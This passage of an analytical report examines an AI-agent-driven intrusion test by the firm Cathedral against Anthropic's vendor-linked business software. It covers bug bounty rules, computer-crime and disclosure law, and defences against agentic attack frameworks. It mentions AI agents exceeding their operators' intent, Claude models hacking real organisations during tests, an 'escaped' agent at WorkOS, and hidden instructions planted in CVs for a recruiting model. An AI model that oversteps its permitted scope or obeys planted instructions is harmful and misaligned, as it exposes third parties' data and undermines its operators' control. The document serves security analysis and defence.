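Anthropic is right that access to its business systems does not amount to a threat to its models. But if Anthropic also means that nothing of national importance could have been exposed, it is claiming too much. That depends on the contents of the messages and transcripts, which Anthropic has not described.

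## Whether the test and its disclosure followed the rules

Anthropic says Cathedral broke the bug bounty programme's rules by not disclosing all of its activity. Cathedral's assurance that it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum doesn't address that charge, because a tester can look at very little data and still fail to report it.

### What would make each statement true

Anthropic's charge is true if its logs show Cathedral doing something that the rules required Cathedral to report but that its report left out. The scope of the charge is unclear. Yildirim presents the incomplete disclosure as the violation itself, but 凤凰网 lists it alongside incomplete compliance with the rules, so Anthropic may have other complaints too.

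Whether Cathedral's disclosure followed the rules depends largely on what it left out. The published rules require testers to give steps that let Anthropic reproduce the flaw and to report any data they come across by accident, but not to list every action. If Cathedral omitted only the days of failed attempts on Anthropic's own software, it probably broke no rule, since bounty reports normally describe what worked. But if it omitted a folder of salaries that an agent had opened, it broke the rule on reporting data.

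Cathedral's statement is true if its agents opened only what they needed to prove that each path worked. But Cathedral measures itself against best practice in security research, and Anthropic's rules are stricter in at least one respect.

### The rules, one by one

Chowdhary calls the programme Cathedral used a vulnerability disclosure programme. Anthropic used to run a separate programme of that kind, but closed it on 7 May 2026 and directed all reports to its bug bounty programme on HackerOne, a website that runs such programmes for many companies (Anthropic, 2026). The old rules excluded any system that a third party owned, operated or controlled, "even where under an Anthropic domain", so they would almost certainly have excluded Cathedral's successful route.

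The bounty rules that Anthropic posted the same day have no such exclusion. They refer to "Anthropic's systems" without defining the phrase. They also offer $100, at Anthropic's discretion, for vulnerabilities that third parties fix in coordination with Anthropic, so the company evidently expected some reports about other people's software. That doesn't establish whether it wanted outsiders to break into that software. The programme also lists the systems it covers, but neither company has said whether the affected programs were on the list.

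The table compares the May rules with what is publicly known. Anthropic can change the rules at any time, so the October version may have differed.

| Rule | What is known | Did Cathedral keep it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test only to find flaws and report them to Anthropic | Cathedral reported its findings, but also wanted to draw attention to AI developers' security, according to 凤凰网 | Arguable |
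| Use a HackerOne email address for test accounts and label every request | Neither company has said | Cannot be judged |
| Avoid tools that generate a lot of traffic | The number of agents and requests is not public | Cannot be judged |
| Exploit a flaw only as far as proof requires | Cathedral says it did | Cannot be judged |
| Do not access the content of communications, except by accident | Cathedral's list includes Slack messages and meeting transcripts | No, if anyone opened them on purpose |
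| Do not download or keep data | Neither company has said | Cannot be judged |
| Report any data accessed by accident | Anthropic says the disclosure was incomplete | Disputed |
| Do not compromise other people's accounts | Nobody has described how the agents moved between systems | Cannot be judged |
| Do not trick staff or demand payment | No account of the test mentions either | Apparently yes |
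| Tell no third party or the public until Anthropic confirms in writing | A newspaper and federal officials had the draft | No, unless Anthropic had agreed |

The rules don't forbid AI agents. Anthropic asks testers to validate every flaw and supply a working demonstration, and it may close theoretical reports written by automated scanners or AI. Cathedral seems to have met these requirements, because Anthropic confirmed the access.

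The rule on communications is the only one that keeping to the "absolute minimum" doesn't satisfy, because it excuses only accidents. A tester who deliberately opens even one Slack message to show that he can has broken it. Cathedral could have followed the rule and still proved its point, for instance by recording the names of the channels it could open without reading the messages. Its draft describes messages about advanced models, so a person or an agent saw enough to know their subject, which a channel's name alone might have revealed.

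Publication looks like the clearest breach of the rules, yet Anthropic reportedly complained about undisclosed activity, not about the newspaper. Anthropic may have agreed to publication, or it may have thought complaining about the press would look worse than the story. It is also not public who gave *The Washington Post* the draft. Telling the vendor was less of a problem, since Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar flaws to other organisations.

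The public facts make it more likely than not that Cathedral broke at least one of the May rules, but they don't show that it broke the rule Anthropic complains about most.

### Why Anthropic's permission may not have been enough

Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow its rules, but it reserves the right to decide whether an effort was in good faith. This kind of promise, which lawyers call a *safe harbour*, binds only Anthropic. The rules contain no such promise from the vendor.

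A tenant can let a locksmith test the door of her own flat, but not the doors of the landlord's office or the neighbours' flats. Rented business software is similar, because the vendor usually owns the servers and may keep other customers' data on them. Anthropic's permission would cover a test of its own settings fairly well, but if the agents exploited an error in code that every customer shares, they were testing something Anthropic had no right to let them test.

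The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court treated this as a question of whether a person is entitled to access a given part of a system. It ruled that a police officer who had looked up a number plate for money had not broken this law, because he was entitled to use the database and his motive did not matter under the statute.

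That helps answer the charge that Cathedral wanted publicity, but it doesn't show that Cathedral had a right to enter. Exploiting a vulnerability means getting in by a route nobody intended to open, so whether Cathedral had that right depends almost entirely on whether it had permission.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court considered a question similar to whether a customer's permission is enough. Power Ventures ran a website that collected people's social media accounts in one place, and Facebook's users had allowed it into theirs. The court thought this permission was arguably enough until Facebook wrote to the company telling it to stop, which meant that the owner of the computers could overrule its users.

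No account of Cathedral's test mentions the vendor objecting beforehand, so the test is closer to the earlier stage of that case. But Facebook's users had handed over their own login details, while Cathedral's agents exploited a vulnerability. The vendor's contract with Anthropic may also have forbidden security tests, as such contracts often do. I doubt a court would find this easy to decide.

Criminal charges seem unlikely all the same. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under this statute for good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must:

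- access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith
- work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals and the public
- use what they learn primarily to make that kind of system, or its users, safer

Cathedral's notice to the vendor counts in its favour on the last point. Cathedral's interest in selling security tools doesn't disqualify it, because most professional researchers are paid by someone with something to sell. But it might not meet the "solely" requirement if the agents kept collecting information after they had proved the flaw.

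The policy guides federal prosecutors and gives researchers no rights they can enforce in court. It doesn't stop a state from prosecuting under its own law or the vendor from suing for its losses. None of the accounts of the intrusion mentions a lawsuit or a criminal investigation.

### When an agent goes further than its operator intended

Anthropic wrote its rules for people, who sometimes open a file inadvertently by clicking on the wrong one. "Inadvertent" is harder to define when an AI agent opens the file, because the agent may have had a reason, such as searching messages for passwords, even though its operator neither wanted nor expected it to look there.

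Anthropic has been in the operator's position. Chowdhary notes that in July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models hacked real organisations during its own tests. *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the company attributed this both to faulty security and to *misalignment*, meaning that the models pursued aims their developers had not intended. It brought in new rules before it resumed testing. Anthropic can therefore hardly argue that an agent always does what its operator wanted.

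An operator shouldn't be excused for everything an agent does unasked, though, because by October 2026 anyone in Cathedral's business knew that agents overstep. It is fairer to ask what limits Cathedral set beforehand, such as whether it gave the agents a list of permitted systems or made them wait for a person's approval before opening messages. An operator has a good claim that the access was an accident if an agent got around sensible limits, but not if the operator told it to find whatever it could. The same facts would matter under the federal statute, which punishes only intentional access.

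Agents also make the ban on keeping data hard to follow. To read a message, an agent's software has to send the text to the computer that runs the model, and operators usually save a log of the whole run. If Cathedral rented its model from another company, the text may have gone to that company too. Read literally, the rule would forbid an agent from reading anything. But deleting the logs to comply would destroy the best record of what Cathedral's agents did.

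Cathedral may not know everything its agents did. If several of them ran for hours and its staff wrote the report from the agents' own summaries, the report could leave out actions that no person at Cathedral had noticed. Anthropic's logs would then include actions missing from the report, even though Cathedral had written it in good faith. This is a guess, but it would explain why both companies seem so confident. The companies could test it by comparing their logs.

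### Telling the vendor before the public

Security researchers have a custom called *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder of a flaw reports it privately to whoever can fix it, allows time for the fix, and only then publishes. This keeps criminals from learning of the flaw while they can still exploit it. Most finders also set a deadline so that the vendor can't delay the fix indefinitely. Project Zero, Google's team for finding flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, allows 45.

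Cathedral says it told both Anthropic and the vendor earlier in October, which is the customary first step. The *Post* published its story on 26 October, so the vendor had at most 25 days' notice. That is short, but a vendor that runs its software on its own servers can often fix it for every customer at once. By 29 October, when 凤凰网 published its account, the vendor had confirmed a fix and Anthropic had switched the software back on. The important question is whether the fix came before the newspaper saw the draft, but nobody has given the date of the fix.

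Even if it came afterwards, the danger was small as long as the draft didn't let a reader identify the product or the flaw. A reporter who knows only that some business program has a flaw can't help an attacker much. Other security firms talk to the press on similar terms. Alt Security, for example, spoke to Matthews while many of the flaws it had found were still unrepaired, but it publicly identified only those that already had a fix.

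Keeping the vendor's name secret made good sense before the repair. It makes less sense afterwards, because the vendor's other customers don't know that they should search their records for earlier intruders, unless the vendor has told them privately. If it hasn't, Cathedral's secrecy now protects the vendor's reputation more than it protects those customers.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets out principles for flaws that the company finds itself. Anthropic aims to notify vendors as soon as possible, to send reports that a person has reviewed, and to send no more of them than recipients can absorb. Cathedral's prompt notice to the vendor fits these principles. But they cover closed-source software, whose code the maker keeps private, only where Anthropic has "appropriate authorization to conduct security research", and neither company has said that Cathedral had the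 vendor's authorisation. By Anthropic's own standard, testing without it would be a bigger failing than anything Cathedral did with the press.

### What Anthropic owed the people in the records

Anthropic's known statements about the intrusion reached the public through the press, and none of the accounts mentions a public notice from the company before 26 October. On that day Anthropic (2026) posted an announcement on its website about the filing for its share offering. The announcement doesn't mention Cathedral, but no conclusion can be drawn from the omission, because US securities rules allow such announcements to contain little more than the basic facts of the offering.

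Vercel and WorkOS both published accounts of their own intrusions in 2026. Anthropic could have done the same, and it would have been in a better position to complain of exaggeration if it had described the event first. But it had no general duty to publish an account, because American law mostly requires companies to notify particular people about particular kinds of data.

Every US state has a law on notifying people whose data a company has lost. California, where Anthropic is based, requires notice when an unauthorised person acquires someone's name together with certain sensitive details, such as a Social Security number, or an email address together with its password. Since January 2026, companies there have generally had 30 days to send it. Business contact details or a salary alone don't trigger the requirement. But human resources systems often hold Social Security numbers and bank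 details, so whether Anthropic had to notify anyone under this law depends on which records the agents opened. Some states, including New York, also require notice when someone accesses such data without copying it.

These laws concern *unauthorised* people. A tester who stays within a company's programme has its permission, so the company can argue that no breach took place. But that argument becomes weaker the more firmly Anthropic insists that Cathedral broke the rules. Without it, Anthropic could still find that no notice was due, but only because of the kind of data involved.

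European law is broader. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, personal data means any information about an identifiable person, including a business contact's email address or an employee's pay. A company must report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. If the systems held Europeans' data and Cathedral did look at little and keep nothing, Anthropic could reasonably have judged the risk to be low. That judgment would depend heavily on Cathedral's own account, which Anthropic says is incomplete.

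California's law on advanced AI, passed in 2025, probably didn't apply. It requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but unauthorised access counts only if it involves model weights and leads to death or injury. Anthropic's notice to federal officials therefore went beyond what these laws required. It isn't clear from the accounts whether Anthropic also told its staff or business contacts, which it could have done privately. It should have told the staff whose pay Cathedral could see, whatever the law required.

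### What Anthropic owed investors

Companies with publicly traded shares must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is *material*, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Anthropic was still private in October, so this duty didn't yet apply, but the law on share offerings did. That law makes a company liable if its registration documents misstate a material fact or leave out one that they needed to include.

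Anthropic had known of Cathedral's findings for days or weeks when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. It could still revise the document before selling any shares. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 2 November and *S-1/A-3*, for an offering of 825 million shares, on 17 November, two days before trading began.

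Judging by what is public, the intrusion probably wasn't material. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2 November amendment showed third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and added new text on AI safety. Losing a sales tool for a few days would have had a negligible effect on revenue of that size. The intrusion could still be material if the Slack messages contained valuable research, or if large customers began to doubt that Anthropic could keep their secrets.

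A company's risk warnings can mislead investors if they say something *could* happen when it already has. Anthropic's filing avoids this in at least one place. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), and in one passage Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its models "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". That sentence is about misuse of Claude. An accurate warning about vendors would also need to say that incidents have already happened, and Cathedral is not the only reason. Intelligize's *When “We’ll Lock It Up” Stops Working* notes that the attack on Mercor earlier in 2026 gave hackers access to training data from Anthropic, among others.

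None of the accounts of the intrusion says whether the filings mention it. If they don't, that alone wouldn't show that Anthropic misled anyone, because a company needn't list every minor incident and investors could read about this one in the newspapers. The SEC also doesn't vouch for what a company files. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard warning that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

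Anthropic has more disclosure duties now that its shares trade publicly. If a similar intrusion happened today, the company would have to disclose it within four business days of judging it material. Its annual reports will also need a cybersecurity section, Item 1C, which must say whether the company has a process for overseeing risks from its vendors.

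## How a company can defend itself against such agents

Between 24 November and 5 December 2026, British and American agencies published several warnings about intruders who use AI agents. The agencies were concerned with criminals and hostile states, but much of their advice also applies to the route Cathedral took. Specialists disagree about whether companies need new kinds of defence against agents or only need to carry out the usual measures faster.

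### Old advice or new defences

Many of the recent attackers used *agentic offensive frameworks*, ready-made programs in which a language model carries out the stages of a break-in. Developers originally designed them for authorised testing. The best known is ARTEX, which was reportedly used to carry out an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said on 24 November that it had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. It added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, likewise says that these frameworks let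 intruders attack more organisations along more paths, but don't change the intruders' methods or the flaws they look for.

If agents use the same weaknesses as people, fixing those weaknesses stops both. The NCSC's evidence for this is good because it comes from real incidents. But an agency mostly hears about attacks that somebody noticed, so its sample would miss a quiet agent using an unknown flaw.

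Companies are slow to follow the advice. Hive Security (2026), a security blog, gives figures from the annual breach report by the telecoms company Verizon. In 2025, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch a flaw that attackers were known to be using, up from 32 days the year before. They fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws listed by CISA, down from 38%.

The main argument for new defences is that AI attacks move much faster than attacks by people. The FBI makes this argument in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), its warning of 5 December, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because an executive order requires the term (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI therefore wants basic countermeasures, such as cancelling stolen credentials and isolating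 affected systems, to run automatically, with people reviewing them afterwards. It also thinks that occasional penetration tests measure only how well a company withstands attackers who work at human speed.

*ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (Zorz, 2026) summarises a different argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems. Roth argues that skilled intruders used to be scarce, so they studied valuable targets closely while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. Agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can use them to search anyone's old web addresses and forgotten connections. He recommends "defensive minimalism", which means limiting what an attacker can reach to the few functions staff need.

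Faster patching is not a full answer to either argument. Kutscher (2026) estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that the first attack came, on average, seven days before the fix was released. Kutscher runs the consulting arm of Mandiant, Google's business for investigating break-ins.

The NCSC sounded more urgent on 1 December, after OpenAI's newest models solved AISI's hardest practice network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, which is familiar advice with a shorter deadline.

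The FBI's recommendations are mostly familiar too. The main disagreement is over how much software should do without waiting for a person. The FBI favours automatic containment. CISA asks organisations to name in advance the people who may take steps that managers have already approved and tested. David Chismon of the NCSC doubts that autonomous defences are mature enough to rely on.

Companies also needed to respond quickly before these agents appeared. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers break-ins during 2025, which it says was not a year of breaches caused by AI. Yet when one criminal group broke into a company and passed the access to another, the median time between the break-in and the handoff was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

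### Knowing and narrowing what programs can read

The FBI tells organisations to list everything they have that faces the internet, including sales-support systems, applications for employees and third-party integrations. Human resources software also belongs on the list, because the FBI associates recent attackers with probing Oracle's human resources software to learn how it organises data.

A list would probably not have closed Cathedral's route. Anthropic switched the affected software back on after the repair, so staff evidently still needed it and would not have removed it. But a list might have revealed unneeded links between that software and other systems. Keeping a list takes staff time, and it goes out of date whenever an employee approves another program. A company can send every new connection through its IT department, but people who have to wait a fortnight for a tool tend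 to bypass the department.

Least privilege is the measure most likely to have made a difference at Anthropic. A company can apply it roughly like this:

1. Record what each program reads over three months or so.
2. Compare that with what its permissions allow.
3. Withdraw the difference, starting with programs that can read staff messages, salaries or passwords.
4. See what stops working, and restore only that.
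5. Repeat the check when the program's job changes.

A tool that posts interview reminders in Slack, for instance, needs to write to one channel and doesn't need to read any.

In the Drift thefts, narrow permissions kept the thieves out of most Google mailboxes even though they had valid tokens. With similarly narrow permissions, a flaw in the vendor's code might have let Cathedral's agents into Anthropic's software without giving them much to read.

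Restricting read access has the greatest downside for an AI assistant that answers questions about the whole company, because it removes much of the reason for buying the assistant.

Companies also have to decide what to repair first. The FBI warns that agents quickly combine several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrator privileges. It advises fixing weaknesses that lie on a path to sensitive data before working through a general list of the most severe flaws. Two minor configuration mistakes in a recruiting program could therefore be more urgent to fix than a critical flaw in a machine that provides no route to such data.

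A company needs to limit what its internal systems can do as well as what they can read. A recruiting program, for example, reads documents from strangers, and if it uses a language model, an applicant can hide instructions for the model in a CV. The FBI says any internal system that reads untrusted material should not be able to make payments, change records or alter settings without a person's approval. There is no report that Cathedral used hidden instructions.

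Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. The FBI wants companies to replace permanent keys with tokens that expire soon and cover one task. Kutscher describes thieves who collect long-lived tokens from one vendor and use them against its customers, as happened with Drift. If a token lasts an hour, a copy left in an old support message will have expired by the time an intruder finds it.

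An integration whose tokens expire every hour has to keep getting new ones, usually with a longer-lasting key. An intruder who steals that key, or controls the integration itself, can do the same. Hourly expiry would hardly have slowed Cathedral's agents if they controlled the vendor's program through a flaw, but it would have hindered them much more if they relied on tokens they found along the way.

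### A worked example

The following company and its numbers are invented. It has 40 connected programs, and each independently has a 5% chance of an exploitable flaw in a given year. The chance that at least one of them has such a flaw is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If all 40 programs can read staff messages, there is also an 87% chance that a flaw exposes the messages at some point in the year. Now suppose the company withdraws that permission from all but six. The chance falls to

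1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

The company gets this result without repairing anything. To get the same result by buying safer software while all 40 programs still read messages, it would need vendors whose chance of a flaw was about 0.8% instead of 5%. Few customers could identify such vendors, let alone find 40 of them.

Faster repair also helps. Suppose each flaw stays open for 43 days and an agent searches the company on a random day. If all 40 programs can read messages, the chance that at least one has an open flaw that day is about 21%. If vendors close each flaw within two days, the chance drops to about 1%. That is a larger gain than the company got from narrowing permissions, but vendors control how quickly they fix flaws, and the two days start only when someone tells the vendor about the flaw.

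All of these results assume that the programs fail independently, which hides two things.

Programs often share a cloud host, a login service or a piece of code, so one mistake can break several of them. In the extreme case, where a single shared component causes every flaw, the chance of any flaw in a year would be only 5%, but a flaw would make all 40 programs fail together.

Programs also connect to each other. Suppose ten of the 34 programs that can't read messages have a connection that lets an intruder take over one of the six that can. Then a flaw in any of 16 programs exposes the messages, and the chance of exposure rises from 26% to about 56%. The Drift thieves used such a connection.

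A company that counts only the programs with direct access to its messages will underestimate its risk. It also has to trace which programs have indirect access through other programs, a kind of work that is tedious for people and that agents do well.

The example also treats every flaw as an exposure, whether or not anyone finds it. That assumption used to be far too pessimistic. If an intruder had time to examine only five of the 40 programs, the chance that at least one of those five had a flaw during the year was about 23%. For an agent that examines all 40, the chance is 87%. Roth's point about scarce attention is mostly about this difference.

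### Keeping research out of office software

CISA recommends barriers within a company's network, and one of these may have kept Cathedral away from the model weights.

The Slack messages are harder to protect. Anthropic could move research discussions to a chat system with no connections to outside vendors' programs. If the messages about advanced models had been there, a flaw in a sales or recruiting tool would not have exposed them.

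Researchers would lose the integrations that make Slack convenient, and would have to remember which conversations belonged in which system. Under pressure, some would paste a result into the wrong window. A company with thousands of staff can afford a second chat system, but would find it hard to get people to like using it. A smaller change would be to keep Slack and bar every third-party program from the research channels, which would give much of the protection with much less annoyance.

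### Limits on bulk reading

A company can cap how much a program may read in an hour. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a sales tool can read a store of 100,000 messages but only 100 of them an hour. An intruder who controls the tool for 12 hours can read 1,200 messages, or 1.2% of the store.

The cap of 1,200 messages protects less than it seems to, because an agent that can search the store first will choose the messages that mention passwords or new models. The cap therefore has to cover searches too.

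A patient spy could also stay under the cap and, at 100 an hour, copy the whole store in about 42 days. Mandiant found that espionage goes unnoticed for a median of 122 days, so the cap helps mainly by giving someone time to notice. It also interferes with legitimate work, such as making a backup or loading a new program with its first data. Administrators lift the cap for such jobs and may forget to restore it.

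### Alerts and automatic cut-off

Intruders who work through approved programs set off few log-in alarms, so defenders have to look for odd behaviour by software they trust. Kutscher recommends alerts for unusual bulk requests and suspicious use of integration tokens. CISA's warning signs also include sudden bursts of activity, security tools that stop running, and outgoing traffic that a system doesn't normally produce.

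The FBI lists several distinctive behaviors of agents: they make decisions fast, quickly change requests that have just failed, and use credentials they have just discovered. Martin reports the NCSC's view that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may do more to avoid detection.

Software usually sends a short label with each request to identify itself, and the FBI has seen attackers use labels containing words such as "authorized" and "security-scan". This is a particular risk for companies with bug bounty programmes, because their security teams may let traffic through if it looks like an approved test. Anthropic's own rules ask genuine testers to label every request, but a criminal can copy the label. A security team therefore needs another way to recognise real testers, such as a list of accounts it has registered beforehand.

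False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose the company with 40 programs checks each of them every hour, and 0.1% of the checks set off a false alarm. It will get about 350 false alarms a year, or roughly one a day. If there is one real intrusion a year, almost all the alerts will be false, and tired staff will start to ignore them.

The same numbers imply that with automatic cut-off, the company would shut off a working program about once a day for no reason. A ten-minute interruption hardly matters for a tool that summarises sales calls, but it might for the system that runs the payroll.

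A sensible compromise is to automate only the steps that are easy to reverse. Software can cancel one program's token within seconds, and a person can issue a new one if the alarm was false. People should still decide whether to take down a whole system. Zorz reports Roth's estimate that this decision can take an hour even when the alert arrives in seconds, so it is worth following CISA's advice to choose the decision-makers in advance. Intruders could also exploit automatic cut-off by setting off alarms on purpose to disrupt the business.

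Automatic cut-off could have shortened Anthropic's response from "the same day" to minutes for activity the monitors flagged, but it would not have stopped activity they missed.

### Response times beside a 12-hour search

Even if Anthropic cut off access on the day of its first alert, it may have been too late to interrupt the search. Cathedral's whole search would fit between an alert at nine in the morning and a cut-off at nine that evening. The outcome also depends on which activity the monitors flagged. Defenders have a chance to keep an agent out if they are alerted when it first probes a program. By the time it opens the last set of messages, an alert mostly helps them document the intrusion.

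A same-day response is still quick by the standards of real break-ins. The table compares the search with the 2025 cases that Mandiant investigated and with two of the vendor intrusions. The medians by who found the intrusion come from a summary on longform.social.

| What happened | How long it took |
| --- | --- |
| Cathedral's agents found access paths | Under 12 hours |
| WorkOS noticed an escaped AI agent | 5 days |
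| An organisation found the intrusion itself | 9 days (median) |
| Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's tokens | 12 days |
| Someone noticed the intrusion, all cases | 14 days (median) |
| An outsider told the organisation | 25 days (median) |
| Someone noticed a case of espionage | 122 days (median) |

The median time to detect an intrusion is 14 days, in which Cathedral's agents could have completed their search 28 times. Most companies would therefore have learned of a similar search well after it ended.

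The comparison is slightly too favorable to Anthropic, because Mandiant's cases include intruders who worked hard to stay hidden, while Cathedral planned to report what it had done. Nobody knows how long the unflagged part of its activity would have continued if it had kept quiet. The median for all cases also rose from 11 days in 2024, largely because Mandiant handled more cases of espionage and of North Koreans who had got IT jobs under false identities.

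Good monitoring probably explains some of the gap between 9 and 25 days. But organisations also tend to catch the clumsy intruders themselves and miss the skilful ones, which outsiders then discover, so the gap would exist even if monitoring saved no time.

Mandiant found that organisations detected 52% of intrusions themselves in 2025, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders alerted them to another 34%, and the attackers announced the remaining 14%, often by demanding a ransom. Anthropic learned of its intrusion in more than one of these ways, since its monitors caught part of the activity and Cathedral reported its findings.

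Anthropic's assurance about other intruders is only as reliable as its logs, and Mandiant criticises the common practice of deleting logs after 90 days. If an intruder stayed for 122 days, the median for espionage, the log of how they got in would be deleted before they left. Mandiant adds that a company without records may have to assume the worst and disclose it. Keeping logs for longer is one of the cheaper measures here, though the logs can themselves contain things worth stealing.

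### Contracts with vendors

Vendors now figure in a large share of break-ins. According to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, Verizon found a third party involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. A customer can ask a vendor to agree to:

- tell it about a suspected breach within a day
- hand over the logs of its data and connections
- delete data the program no longer needs
- allow security tests, including tests by people in the customer's bug bounty programme

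The right to test would have mattered most in this case. If Anthropic had got the vendor's agreement beforehand, there would be much less doubt about whether Cathedral had permission to look for flaws in the vendor's software. The vendor's logs would also make Anthropic's statement about other intruders easier to believe.

Even if a vendor notifies its customers within 24 hours, as promised, the warning may come too late. An intruder read Uber's data only a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials.

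Customers also recover little money through their contracts after a breach. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that IBM puts the average cost of a breach at $6 million, up from $4.99 million a year earlier. Vendors commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If a program costs $50,000 a year (an invented price), a cap of one year's fees leaves the customer with more than 99% of an average loss. Anthropic could probably get better terms than most customers.

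### Testing with one's own agents

A company can also use agents to test its own systems before an attacker does. The FBI recommends automated testing because it can find ways for a minor account to gain wider powers. Futurescot, a Scottish technology publication, describes a longer-term plan from the NCSC in which "red" agents look for weaknesses and "blue" agents detect and contain break-ins.

The price of testing is no longer much of an obstacle. Solving AISI's hardest network with the newest OpenAI model typically cost $168. At that price, nightly testing would cost about $61,000 a year, not counting the people who check the results. Some agents in the university study were wrong nearly half the time, so checking could easily cost more than the model.

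If Anthropic had regularly run agents as good as Cathedral's against the same programs, it would have had a fair chance of finding the same paths. It has the models and staff to do this, but neither company has said whether Anthropic did. Without the vendor's consent, Anthropic could have tested only the settings, permissions and tokens it controlled.

Such tests carry their own risks. Several developers' agents got into strangers' systems during security tests in 2026, so a company has to put firm limits on where its agents can go. A full list of working access paths is also valuable to an attacker, so it shouldn't be stored in Slack.

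The tests can measure the defenders as well as the software. Mandiant advises companies to time how long their security teams take to detect and respond to a realistic attack. The team must not know the date of the test. If agents can read 1,000 staff messages before anyone cuts them off, the company has a figure it can try to improve, which is much more useful than knowing only that the team responded the same day.
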